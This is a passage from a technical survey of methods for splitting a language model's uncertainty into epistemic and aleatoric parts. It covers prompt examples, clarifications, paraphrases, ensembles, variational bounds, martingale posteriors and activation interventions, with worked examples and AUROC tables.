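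On small problems where the posterior can be sampled almost exactly, the gradient score's rank correlation with the true epistemic variance was between 0.44 and 0.99 for classification and 0.81 for a nonlinear regression. On the regression, a method that estimates Σ from the training data reached 0.97. The gradient score's main source of error there was its assumption that every weight is equally uncertain.

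The next table shows how well the scores predicted whether a language model's answer was correct, as AUROC averaged over four models. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length (epistemic) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| p(1 − p) (aleatoric) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |

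The formula may explain the near-chance result on TriviaQA. For a yes/no output with log-odds z, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z, so the score contains the factor [p(1 − p)]². This factor is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.99. A confident mistake therefore gets a low epistemic score unless its log-odds are extremely sensitive to the weights. Grünefeld and colleagues note that on factual recall a model may be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

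Another limitation is that σ² is unknown. The method can still rank one model's answers by epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, but adding the two estimates or calculating the epistemic share of the total requires knowing σ². Its main advantage is speed, since it ran 46 to 107 times faster than the methods it was compared with.

The follow-up on reasoning mixes the two formulations, using variance for the epistemic part and both p(1 − p) and entropy for the aleatoric part. The two aleatoric measures can differ considerably. If a model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.9, then p(1 − p) is 0.09 however the other 0.1 is distributed. The entropy is 0.325 nats if one alternative gets the whole 0.1 and 1.016 nats if a thousand alternatives share it equally. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues tracked all three measures along the model's written reasoning and used their averages and trends to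 predict whether the final answer would be correct. The AUROC reached 0.807 on school mathematics problems. Among predictors that used a single measure, the epistemic one did slightly worse than either aleatoric one.

### Examples in the prompt and decoding settings

Early work on language models looked for something cheaper to vary than weights. Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, varied the examples in the prompt. They gave Llama 2 models text classification tasks, such as naming the emotion in a sentence, with four different sets of labelled examples. For each set S they obtained a distribution over the labels and then split the entropy of the average distribution:

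$$H[y]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[H[y\mid S]\big]}_{\text{they call this epistemic}}+\underbrace{I(y;S)}_{\text{they call this aleatoric}} .$$

These labels are the reverse of the Bayesian ones. The paper treats the examples as data, so it attributes disagreement between example sets to the data and the remaining uncertainty to the model and its settings. Ideally it would also have sampled different weights, but it used beam search instead, a decoding method that keeps several highly probable continuations (ten, in this case). All ten come from the same weights, so the within-term is close to the entropy of a single model's prediction, which would be high even for a model that correctly gave each side of a fair coin a probability of one half.

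The other label is also doubtful, because disagreement between example sets shrinks as the sets grow. In the opening regression example, with 15 examples and a new input at x = 10, the noise variance was 1 and the epistemic variance 6.67. Each new set of 15 examples would give a different estimated slope, so the predicted mean at x = 10 would have a variance of 6.67 across sets (the between-term). Each set's own prediction would have a variance of 7.67 (the within-term). With 1,500 examples per set, the between-term would fall to 0.07 and the within-term to 1.07. The between-term therefore behaves like epistemic uncertainty, while the within-term contains all the noise and each prediction's epistemic variance.

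One of Ling and colleagues' results also fits their labels poorly. They replaced the emotion examples with examples from an unrelated grammar task and tested how well each measure detected the change. If the mutual information captured problems with the examples, it should have done well, but its AUROC was 0.607, compared with 0.941 for the within-term. This is probably because irrelevant examples raise the entropy of the model's predictions within every set without making the predictions differ much between sets. With the largest model and examples that covered every label, the within-term also predicted wrong answers better than the mutual information on all five datasets.

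In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) varied only the decoding strategy, the rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. Four models wrote ten stories for each of 500 prompts under each of five strategies. The researchers scored how much the ten stories in each set differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. They called the variance of these scores between strategies epistemic and the variance within a strategy aleatoric. The epistemic share ranged from 39.4% to 72.0% across models.

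This share is hard to see as a lack of knowledge, because the user chooses the decoding strategy and no training data could reveal which one is true. The aleatoric term is also unusual, because it measures how much the diversity of the stories differs from prompt to prompt. It would be zero if every prompt produced equally varied stories, however unpredictable each story was.

### Clarifications of an ambiguous question

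The question "Who is the president of this country?" is ambiguous because it doesn't name the country. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) decompose a model's uncertainty about such questions. A language model writes several clarifications C of the question, such as "This country refers to the US". The model under test then answers each clarified version, and the entropy of the pooled answers splits into $I(y;C)$ and $\mathbb{E}_C[H[y\mid C]]$. Hou and colleagues call the first term, the mutual information, aleatoric because the question stays ambiguous no matter how well the model learns. They treat the remaining term as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

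Hou and colleagues' label for the mutual information is easier to defend than Ling and colleagues', because more training data would not reveal which country the user meant. Their epistemic label is correct only if ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. They state this assumption and acknowledge that their reading "diverges from the traditional definition" of epistemic uncertainty. They focus on the ambiguity term.

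Hou and colleagues tested their method on GPT-3.5 with 200 AmbigQA questions, measuring how well each score separated ambiguous from unambiguous ones. The mutual information with clarifications written by GPT-4 reached an AUROC of 0.717. *Semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning and takes the entropy of the groups, scored 0.549. A method that varies the prompt's examples instead, with the usual Bayesian labels, scored 0.536. Its average aleatoric estimate was 0.13 for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. With the dataset's own clarifications, the AUROC of Hou and colleagues' method rose to 0.898, so much of the error came from clarifications that missed the real ambiguity.

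Walha and colleagues kept the clarifications and the labels but changed the entropy. Grouping answers by meaning treats any two answers as either the same or different, although "extremely high" is closer to "somewhat high" than to "low". Their *spectral* method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then computes the similarity of every pair of answers, from 0 to 1, and divides the matrix of similarities by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of this matrix are never negative and add to 1, so the method treats them as probabilities and computes their entropy, called the *von Neumann entropy*.

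With two answers of similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. Two unrelated answers (k = 0) have an entropy of 0.693 nats, the same as a fair coin, and two identical answers (k = 1) have an entropy of 0. At k = 0.8 the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.325 nats. Ordinary entropy would be 0 if the two answers fell into the same group and 0.693 nats if they didn't.

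| Test of ambiguity detection (AUROC) | Hou and colleagues' method | Spectral method |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Phi-4 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| AmbigInst, Phi-4 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.697 | 0.860 |

The improvement is large on AmbigInst, an artificial dataset of ambiguous instructions that Hou and colleagues created. On the real questions in AmbigQA, it is modest for Phi-4 and negligible for Llama 4 Maverick, given that the test used only 200 questions.

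### Paraphrases, and variance for text

Many commercial models return text without token probabilities. Ling and colleagues recommend variance for such models because it requires only the outputs. Entropy can also be estimated from outputs alone, as Hou and colleagues did by sampling ten answers and counting how often each meaning occurred. But counts from so few samples are crude. If all ten answers differ, the estimate is ln 10 ≈ 2.303 nats, whether they are close variants or contradict each other. Variance also takes into account how far apart the answers are, which helps when each one occurs only once.

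The difficulty is that variance needs numbers. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, extend it to text by replacing each answer with an embedding $e$. If W is the wording of the question, $\mu_W$ the average embedding of the answers to that wording and $\bar e$ the overall average, the law of total variance becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e-\bar e\rVert^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert e-\mu_W\rVert^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mu_W-\bar e\rVert^2}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

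This is the ordinary variance decomposition, summed over the coordinates of the embedding. Its results depend on the embedding, just as the variance of ordered categories depends on the numbers assigned to them. An embedding that places "1912" near "1913" will give a small variance to answers that a historian might consider equally wrong.

Cox and colleagues paraphrase the question. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" becomes "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The meaning is the same, so a model that responded only to meaning would give the same distribution of answers to both. They call the variance between paraphrases epistemic and the variance within a paraphrase aleatoric.

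In the main test, GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions 12 times each. When all 12 answers were to one wording of the question, total variance predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.835. Spreading the 12 answers over four paraphrases raised this to 0.874, and raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.801 to 0.831. For both measures, a new wording provided more information than another answer to the old one, and variance predicted errors slightly better than entropy in both setups.

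Cox and colleagues also compared the epistemic share for two versions of Llama 2, using two paraphrases of each question and six answers to each paraphrase. On TriviaQA, the share was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model, which was further trained on human feedback. Even if a model's answers didn't depend on wording, its measured share would be above zero, because averages of six answers differ by chance. They put this baseline at one divided by the number of answers per paraphrase, or 16.7%. With six paraphrases and only two answers to each, the baseline is 50% and the measured shares were 52.8% and 53.5%, so most of the apparent epistemic variance in that setting could be sampling noise.

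Sensitivity to wording is a narrower idea than lack of knowledge. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase has no epistemic variance by this measure, although better training data could correct the error.

### Several different models

Comparing different models can reveal some of these consistent mistakes. *Uncovering Confident Failures* uses a small ensemble of language models of similar size. It measures how similar a model's answers are to each other and to the other models' answers. The gap between these two similarities is the epistemic term. The sum of the aleatoric and epistemic terms predicted correctness better than the aleatoric term alone. The epistemic term helped most on tasks with nearly unique correct answers, where it exposed confident errors.

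If similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings of length 1, this gap equals the epistemic variance of the embeddings, because the cosine is then 1 minus half the squared distance between them. The equality holds if the second average draws both models independently, and so sometimes compares a model with itself. For example, if the average similarity is 0.9 within a model and 0.4 across the ensemble, the aleatoric variance is 0.1, the epistemic variance is 0.5 and the total is 0.6.

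The models in such an ensemble are not samples from any one model's posterior. They may disagree because one of them is weaker, which reveals little about the others' epistemic uncertainty. Agreement is not conclusive either. Lin and colleagues warn that systems with shared training histories can make the same errors.

### The reversed labels

Whether a paper calls the between-term epistemic or aleatoric depends largely on what it varies.

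| Source | What varies | Measure | Between-term | Within-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian usage | Hypotheses or weights | Entropy or variance | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Grünefeld and colleagues | Weights, by approximation | Label-wise variance | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Ling and colleagues, main version | Prompt examples | Entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Ling and colleagues, appendix | Model settings | Variance | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
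| Hou and colleagues | Clarifications | Entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Walha and colleagues | Clarifications | Von Neumann entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Cox and colleagues | Paraphrases | Variance of embeddings | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Garces Arias and colleagues | Decoding strategies | Variance of diversity scores | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| *Uncovering Confident Failures* | Models | Similarity of answers | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

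Ling and colleagues' variance version follows the Bayesian labelling, unlike their entropy version. It conditions on the model's settings instead of the examples, and calls the variance of the mean answer across settings epistemic. Both versions classify uncertainty caused by the examples as aleatoric and uncertainty caused by the settings as epistemic. The entropy version also classifies the randomness that remains when both are fixed as epistemic, while the variance version classifies it as aleatoric. If the model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the examples and settings, the entropy version labels all 0.693 nats epistemic, and the variance version labels the whole variance of 0.25 aleatoric. A user who switched from entropy to variance because a model's token probabilities were unavailable could reach the opposite conclusion about the same answers.

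The uncertainty that comes from rewording a question can also be labelled either aleatoric or epistemic. Clarifications are meant to change the meaning and paraphrases to preserve it, which justifies different labels in principle, but the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. For their tests of total uncertainty, Hou and colleagues produced the "clarifications" by asking a model to rephrase the question. Under their labels, disagreement between those versions would be aleatoric, while Cox and colleagues would call it epistemic.

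Vashurin and colleagues (November 2026) argue that the within-term in the clarification methods is not epistemic. A perfect model would assign the correct probability to every reading of the question and to every answer to each reading. Its within-term would still be above zero if the outcome were random once the question was clear, as it is for "Will this fair coin land heads?" Calling that term epistemic would wrongly suggest that the model could be improved. For a perfect model, the label is correct only if each clear question has a single certain answer, in which case the term is zero.

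Their alternative varies the intended meaning z and the model θ together and splits the entropy into three parts:

$$H[y]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z,\theta}\big[H[y\mid z,\theta]\big]}_{\text{residual aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;z\mid\theta)}_{\text{specification}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The specification term is the uncertainty a user could remove by clarifying the question. The epistemic term keeps its Bayesian meaning and is zero for a single model. Vashurin and colleagues interpret that zero as a limit on what one set of weights can express, not as evidence that the model's knowledge is complete. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) also replaces the two-way split with three sources, but its sources are ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in decoding.

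The specification term detected ambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of 0.668 when computed with the fine-tuned copies of the larger Gemma model, compared with 0.546 for the epistemic term and 0.507 for the residual term. The residual term was the best of the three at predicting errors on unambiguous questions, at 0.774, but the ordinary average entropy, computed without any clarifications, reached 0.836. Adding clarifications therefore helped to find unclear questions but not wrong answers. The advantage on unclear questions also depended on the data. For questions about passages with key information deleted, the specification term detected the deletion with an AUROC of 0.771, only slightly above the 0.761 for the ordinary average entropy.

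The specification term can also overstate the benefit of asking the user. Suppose a yes/no question has two equally likely readings. One model gives "yes" probability 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second, and another model does the reverse. Each model's prediction is 50:50 until the question is clarified, so the epistemic term is zero and the specification term is 0.693 nats. But clarifying the question leaves the pooled prediction at 50:50, because the models contradict each other on both readings. The clarification would help only someone who already knew which model was right. If the decomposition splits off the meaning before the model, as in $I(y;z)+I(y;\theta\mid z)$, the specification term is zero and the epistemic term is 0.693 nats.

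## How can the split be computed when the parameter cannot be sampled?

A language model outputs predictions, not samples of the hidden task θ, so Jayasekera and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) work with the model's own answers. They ask it an extra question, add its answer to the prompt, and measure how much uncertainty about the original question remains. They call this *variational uncertainty decomposition*.

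One of their regression tasks has the same settings as the earlier linear regression table, with 15 examples, x values around 1 and a noise variance of 4. The true line is y = 3 − x. Suppose the model has to predict y at x = −3. It is then given an *auxiliary query*, which is an extra input z such as −3.1, and samples an answer u, say 7.4. The pair (−3.1, 7.4) is added to the examples in the prompt, and the model predicts y at x = −3 again. If the original examples already determine the line, the added point changes nothing and the remaining spread is noise. Otherwise, the model uses the point as evidence, so its prediction moves towards it and usually narrows.

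The aleatoric estimate is the remaining entropy or variance, averaged over many sampled answers. Subtracting it from the total gives the epistemic estimate. In the general identity of Walha and colleagues, W is now the auxiliary answer.

### Why the estimates are bounds

Both proofs assume that a hidden θ exists and that y is independent of the auxiliary answer u once θ is known, so u gives information about y only through θ. The posterior after seeing u, averaged over the answers the model might give, also equals the current posterior.

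For entropy, apply the entropic decomposition to the prompt that includes one particular answer u, then average over u:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[H[y\mid u]\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u\big[I(y;\theta\mid u)\big]}_{\text{gap}} .$$

The first term on the right is the true aleatoric entropy, because averaging over $u$ recovers the current posterior. The left-hand side exceeds this term by the mutual information that remains once the auxiliary answer is known. That information cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the aleatoric part. Subtracting the left-hand side from $H[y]$ gives $I(y;u)$, a lower bound on the epistemic part $I(y;\theta)$.

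For variance, the law of total variance takes the place of the entropic decomposition:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\mathrm{Var}[y\mid u]\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[y\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\mu(\theta)\mid u]\big]}_{\text{gap}} .$$

Here the gap is the variance of the mean that remains once the auxiliary answer is known. Subtracting the left-hand side from the total variance leaves $\mathrm{Var}_u\big[\mathbb{E}[y\mid u]\big]$, which measures how much the predicted mean varies across auxiliary answers. This variance cannot exceed the epistemic variance.

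The box of 90% and 10% coins can be used to check the method. Before any toss, the total entropy is 0.693 nats, of which 0.368 is mutual information. After one imagined toss, the next toss matches it with probability 0.82, so the entropy falls to 0.471 nats. The method therefore recovers 0.222 nats, or 60% of the mutual information. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0.148, so the method recovers 0.102 of the 0.16 epistemic variance, or 64%.

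The variance gap closes once the auxiliary answer determines the mean of y, but the entropy gap closes only once it determines the whole distribution. In the earlier example, two hypotheses have equal means, but one predicts exactly 0.5 and the other predicts 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single auxiliary answer at the same input identifies the right hypothesis, so the entropy version recovers all 0.693 nats. The variance version also has no gap, but only because the epistemic variance was zero from the start. The method therefore cannot detect uncertainty that the formulation it estimates leaves out.

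### How much one answer recovers

Jayasekera and colleagues work out the gap for a Gaussian model, in which an unknown mean has a Gaussian prior and each observation adds Gaussian noise. If the noise variance and prior variance are both 4, then after one observation the variance of the mean is 1/(1/4 + 1/4) = 2, and the total predictive variance is 2 + 4 = 6. One auxiliary answer would reduce the variance of the mean to 1/(1/4 + 2/4) = 1.33 and the predictive variance to 5.33.

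The method therefore estimates an aleatoric variance of 5.33 instead of 4, and an epistemic variance of 0.67 instead of 2. The true mutual information is ½ ln(6/4) = 0.203 nats, but the method gives ½ ln(6/5.33) = 0.059. Adding more auxiliary answers to the same query closes this gap only slowly.

| Auxiliary answers | Average remaining variance | Epistemic variance recovered | Mutual information recovered (nats) |
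|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.33 | 0.67 (33%) | 0.059 (29%) |
| 2 | 5.00 | 1.00 (50%) | 0.091 (45%) |
| 8 | 4.40 | 1.60 (80%) | 0.155 (76%) |
| 18 | 4.20 | 1.80 (90%) | 0.178 (88%) |

The algorithm uses only one auxiliary answer at a time, so the first row is the relevant one. How bad the loss is depends on the noise. For a Gaussian process, Jayasekera and colleagues give the entropy gap when the auxiliary query repeats the original input. With $V_a$ for the noise variance and $V_e$ for the epistemic variance, it is

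$$\tfrac12\ln\Big(2-\frac{V_a}{V_e+V_a}\Big)=\tfrac12\ln(1+s),$$

where $s=V_e/(V_a+V_e)$ is the epistemic share of the variance. The true mutual information is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-s)$, so the method recovers

$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-s)-\tfrac12\ln(1+s)=-\tfrac12\ln(1-s^2).$$

When s is small, the true value is about s/2 and the recovered value is about s²/2, so the recovered fraction is about s. For variance the fraction is exactly s, because the method recovers $V_e^2/(V_a+V_e)=s\,V_e$. If 5% of the variance is epistemic, repeating the query recovers about 5% of the epistemic part.

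Jayasekera and colleagues conclude from the same formula that the epistemic estimate is good near the examples, where $V_e$ is close to zero. The absolute error does vanish there, but so does the recovered fraction. The next table applies the formulas to the earlier regression example.

| x | Epistemic variance | Recovered | Mutual information (nats) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
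| −3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.144 | 0.032 |
| −7 | 4.53 | 2.41 | 0.379 | 0.166 |
| −15 | 17.33 | 14.08 | 0.837 | 0.540 |

The method ranks the inputs correctly by epistemic variance but exaggerates the relative differences between them. From x = 1 to x = −15, the true epistemic variance grows 65-fold, while the recovered epistemic variance grows 845-fold. The method counts the missing epistemic variance as aleatoric, so it overstates the aleatoric variance by the same fraction s. In this example, its aleatoric estimate would rise from 4.25 at x = 1 to 7.25 at x = −15, although the noise variance is 4 everywhere.

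If the noise differs between inputs, the estimate can rank them incorrectly by epistemic variance. An input with $V_e=2$ and $V_a=4$ has twice the epistemic variance of one with $V_e=1$ and $V_a=0.01$, but a repeated query gives estimates of 0.67 for the first and 0.99 for the second. Unlike true epistemic variance, the estimate depends on the noise, so it lacks one of the properties that distinguish variance from mutual information.

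For the prediction at x = −3, repeating the input recovers 25% of the epistemic variance, while querying x = −15 would recover 72%, because a distant point constrains the slope much more. The best single query, at x = −63, recovers 81%. Most of the rest is uncertainty about the line's height, which a single extra point barely reduces. These figures assume that the model treats the data as an exact straight line over any distance. In a Gaussian process whose correlations fade with distance, a remote query recovers almost nothing, and the best queries are close to the input.

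### The algorithm

The procedure for one input x has five steps.

1. **Predict with shuffled examples.** The program puts the examples in L random orders, averages the model's predictions, and computes the total entropy or variance. For numerical outputs it fits a Gaussian to sampled answers.
2. **Generate candidate queries.** Most of the classification plots used 15 candidates and the regression plots used five.
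3. **Answer each query and predict again.** For labels, the program tries every possible answer and weights the results by the answers' probabilities. For numbers, it samples several answers. Each answer joins the examples, and the program again shuffles, predicts and computes the remaining uncertainty.
4. **Filter by KL divergence.** For each query, the program pools the new predictions over all the answers and compares the pool with the original prediction. It discards the query if the divergence is too large.
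5. **Take the minimum.** The smallest average remaining uncertainty among the surviving queries is the aleatoric estimate, capped at the total. Subtraction gives the epistemic estimate.

A yes/no question with 15 candidates takes 46 predictions for each of the L orders: one for the original question, 15 for the auxiliary answers and 30 for the new predictions.

Shuffling only approximately removes the order effects described earlier, because 15 examples have about 1.3 trillion possible orders. Shuffling also affects the split. Suppose that, whatever the auxiliary answer, the model predicts heads with probability 0.9 under half of the orders and 0.1 under the other half. The averaged prediction is then 50:50 both before and after the auxiliary answer is added. The method would count all 0.693 nats as aleatoric, although they come from the model's sensitivity to order, not the coin.

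Jayasekera and colleagues compared four ways of generating queries: drawing inputs at random, repeating x, adding a little noise to x, and searching with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next candidate. With Qwen2.5-7B on a yes/no task, repeating x gave the lowest aleatoric estimates (average rank 1.29 out of 4) but changed the pooled prediction most (average rank 3.43). A lower estimate is an improvement only while the bound holds, and a shifted prediction is evidence that the bound doesn't hold. Repeating x produces only one candidate, so they omit the filter for that method.

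For continuous inputs, the method uses small perturbations, with noise a tenth as large as the spread of the examples' inputs. For text, another language model rephrases the question. A slightly perturbed query behaves much like a repeated one. In the regression example, moving the query from −3 to −3.2 would raise the recovered share of the epistemic variance only from 25% to 26%.

Taking the minimum is valid because every query gives an upper bound, and the smallest is the tightest. However, the proofs concern exact averages, and the minimum of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose five queries all have a true remaining variance of 5.33, as in the Gaussian example, and the program estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.5. The expected minimum is 4.75, so the epistemic estimate becomes 1.25 instead of 0.67. This is closer to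 the true value of 2, but only because of noise in the estimates. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected minimum would be 3.59, which is below the true aleatoric variance of 4 and therefore no longer an upper bound on it.

### What fails without exchangeability

Both proofs depend on a hidden θ, whose existence follows from exchangeability by de Finetti's theorem. Without exchangeability, the remaining uncertainty can fall for reasons unrelated to learning about θ. For example, a model might predict heads with probability 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, but with probability 0.8 whenever the prompt contains an auxiliary answer, whichever answer it is. The entropy then drops from 0.693 to 0.500 nats, and subtraction gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.193 nats, even though the auxiliary answer carries no information about the next toss.

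The KL filter can catch this error, because the martingale property requires the pooled prediction after the auxiliary query to equal the original one. Here the pooled probability of heads is 0.8, and the KL divergence from 50:50 is 0.193 nats.

Whether the filter discards the query depends on the threshold, which Jayasekera and colleagues set separately for each input, as the r-th smallest divergence among that input's candidates. A smaller r makes the filter stricter. This keeps some candidates available everywhere, but it makes the filter a ranking instead of a test. If every candidate shifts the prediction badly, the least bad ones still pass. (The main text and the pseudocode also take the divergence in opposite directions, which matters little when it is small.)

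Even a divergence of exactly zero does not guarantee that the computed epistemic uncertainty reflects uncertainty about a hidden θ. Suppose the model's predictions follow the gambler's fallacy, with a probability of heads of 0.1 after a head and 0.9 after a tail. Averaged over the model's own 50:50 answers for the auxiliary toss, the prediction is still 50:50, so the query passes any filter. The remaining entropy is 0.325 nats, which gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.368 nats, the same value as if the auxiliary toss had revealed which coin came from the box. No hidden θ could produce this behaviour, because in an exchangeable sequence of unlimited length one head cannot make another less likely.

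The loophole exists because the filter tests exchangeability only partially. Jayasekera and colleagues cite a theorem by Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini that gives two conditions, together necessary and sufficient for exchangeability. The prediction must not depend on the order of the past examples, and swapping the next two outcomes must not change their joint probability, however many examples came before. Checking every such swap is infeasible, so the filter checks only a consequence of the second condition, that the next outcome and the one after it have the same distribution. They acknowledge that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be Bayesian, and they treat the threshold as a measure of how approximate the analysis is.

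Whether the assumption holds also appears to depend on the task. Liu et al. (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) on prediction tasks. The networks matched the Bayes-optimal solution on tasks like those in training, but did not necessarily perform Bayesian inference when the tasks shifted.

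### An exact alternative for variance

The gambler's fallacy would be easy to detect from the covariance of the two answers, which is −0.2. In a Bayesian model it cannot be negative, because it equals the epistemic variance. Falck and colleagues state this relation for repeated observations of one quantity, and the same argument works at a fixed input. Given θ, two answers u and y to the same question are independent and both have mean μ(θ), so

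$$\mathrm{Cov}(u,y)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mu(\theta)^2\big]-\bar\mu^2=\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\mu(\theta)].$$

The covariance between the auxiliary answer and the next one equals the epistemic variance exactly. In the Gaussian example it is 2, whereas the variational method recovers 0.67 from the same pair. For the box of coins, the probability of two heads is 0.41, so the covariance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, which is again the exact value.

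The variational method finds less epistemic uncertainty because it measures how much the prediction narrows, and a single noisy answer can narrow it only a little. The covariance depends on how strongly the prediction follows the answer, which gives the epistemic variance directly. Like the variational method, it relies on exchangeability, but it does not provide a bound. A model that simply copies the nearest answer in its prompt would have a high covariance and appear to have a lot of epistemic uncertainty. Entropy has no equally simple counterpart, since two answers do not determine the mutual information between y and θ.

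### Long runs of generated data

A program can let the model generate a whole future dataset instead of adding one answer. Fong, Holmes and Walker proposed this for predictive models in general in *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021). The program samples the next observation from the model's prediction, adds it to the data, and repeats these steps over and over. It then calculates the quantity of interest, such as the share of heads or the slope of a fitted line, from the completed dataset. Repeating the whole run many times gives a distribution for that quantity, called the *martingale posterior*.

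For the box of coins, nearly every run would end with a share of heads close to 0.9 or 0.1, in the right proportions, so the runs would reproduce the ordinary posterior. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) notes that the two posteriors coincide whenever the sequence is exchangeable, a result it traces to Joseph Doob's 1949 work. Falck and colleagues point out that the construction needs only the martingale property, which makes the predictions converge, as the run proceeds, to a limit that takes the place of θ.

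To compute the split from the runs, the program usually fits a *proxy model*, such as a logistic regression, to each completed dataset and treats the fitted parameters as samples of θ in the ordinary entropy or variance decomposition. In the Gaussian example, the average of m generated values has a variance of 2 + 4/m across runs, so this estimate of the epistemic variance starts too high and falls towards 2 as m grows. The variational estimate approaches 2 from below. Each needs about 40 generated values to come within 0.1 of 2.

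Jayasekera and colleagues object that the proxy's parameters are not the θ of unknown form that de Finetti's theorem provides, so the proxy's split may differ from the language model's. They tested four proxies on two yes/no tasks with Qwen2.5-14B. All four were logistic models, three with polynomial features of increasing degree and one with a kernel, which predicts from similarity to the data points. The table gives the distance between each proxy's total entropy and the language model's predictive entropy across the test inputs. For a perfect proxy, this distance would be close to zero.

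| Proxy model | Logistic regression data | Two-moons data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| Quadratic | 3.62 | 2.80 |
| Cubic | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| Kernel | 7.82 | 1.53 |

The kernel proxy was the worst on one dataset and the best on the other for all three language models tested. A linear model had produced the data in the first dataset, yet the cubic proxy matched the language model better than the linear proxy did, so a user who picked the proxy from knowledge of the true process would have chosen the wrong one.

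Instead of using the proxy, Falck and colleagues note that one can take the model's own prediction at the end of each run. Averaging the entropy or variance of these final predictions gives exactly the variational estimate, with the whole run serving as auxiliary data. The two approaches then differ only in the length of the run. Shorter runs give a looser bound, while longer runs give the model more chances to depart from Bayesian prediction. Falck and colleagues calculate that if the model departs with probability p at each step, the chance of at least one departure in m steps is $1-(1-p)^m$. At 1% per step, that is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Long runs are also slow, because each generated value depends on those before it.

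Falck and colleagues used such runs to test whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks at the right rate as coin tosses accumulate in the prompt. They measured how much the share of heads varied across runs half as long as the data. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, this variation shrank more slowly than in a Bayesian model, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt contained few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian model.

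The martingale posterior is better supported for models built for tables of data. TabPFN is a transformer trained on synthetic datasets to predict a table's missing column in context. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to TabPFN and obtained credible sets (ranges meant to contain the true value with a stated probability) whose actual coverage was close to the stated one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) gives a more efficient sampling procedure for the same kind of network and proves that it converges. Being able to choose the quantity is useful here, because a scientist can get the uncertainty in a particular regression coefficient even if that coefficient isn't the network's hidden θ. Splitting the uncertainty of the network's own prediction, however, requires the chosen quantity to be θ.

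### Intervening on internal activations

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, try to extract the inferred task from inside the network, without adding generated data to the prompt. They build on *function vectors*, which are patterns of internal activity that carry the task implied by the prompt's examples. Adding such a vector to the network's activity can make the network perform the task even when the prompt contains no examples.

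To find which attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) represent the task, Chung and colleagues give the network examples with shuffled labels, which usually make its predictions worse. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled prompts. They keep the 20 heads whose replacement most increases the probability of the right answer.

For a new prompt, the method sums the outputs of those heads at the last token. The result, called a *self-function vector*, is meant to represent the task as inferred from that prompt. The method then runs the prompt again, adds the vector to the network's activations about a third of the way through its layers, and takes the entropy of the resulting prediction as the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the total entropy minus this value.

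The justification is that the modified prediction approximates $p(y\mid\theta)$ for a θ drawn from the posterior. But the aleatoric part is an average over the posterior, and the method uses a single vector, fixed for a given prompt. If that vector summarises the whole posterior instead of one hypothesis, the estimate would miss the epistemic part. For the box of coins, a summary of "either coin, equally likely" would still give a prediction of 50:50 and an aleatoric entropy of 0.693 nats, when the true value is 0.325.

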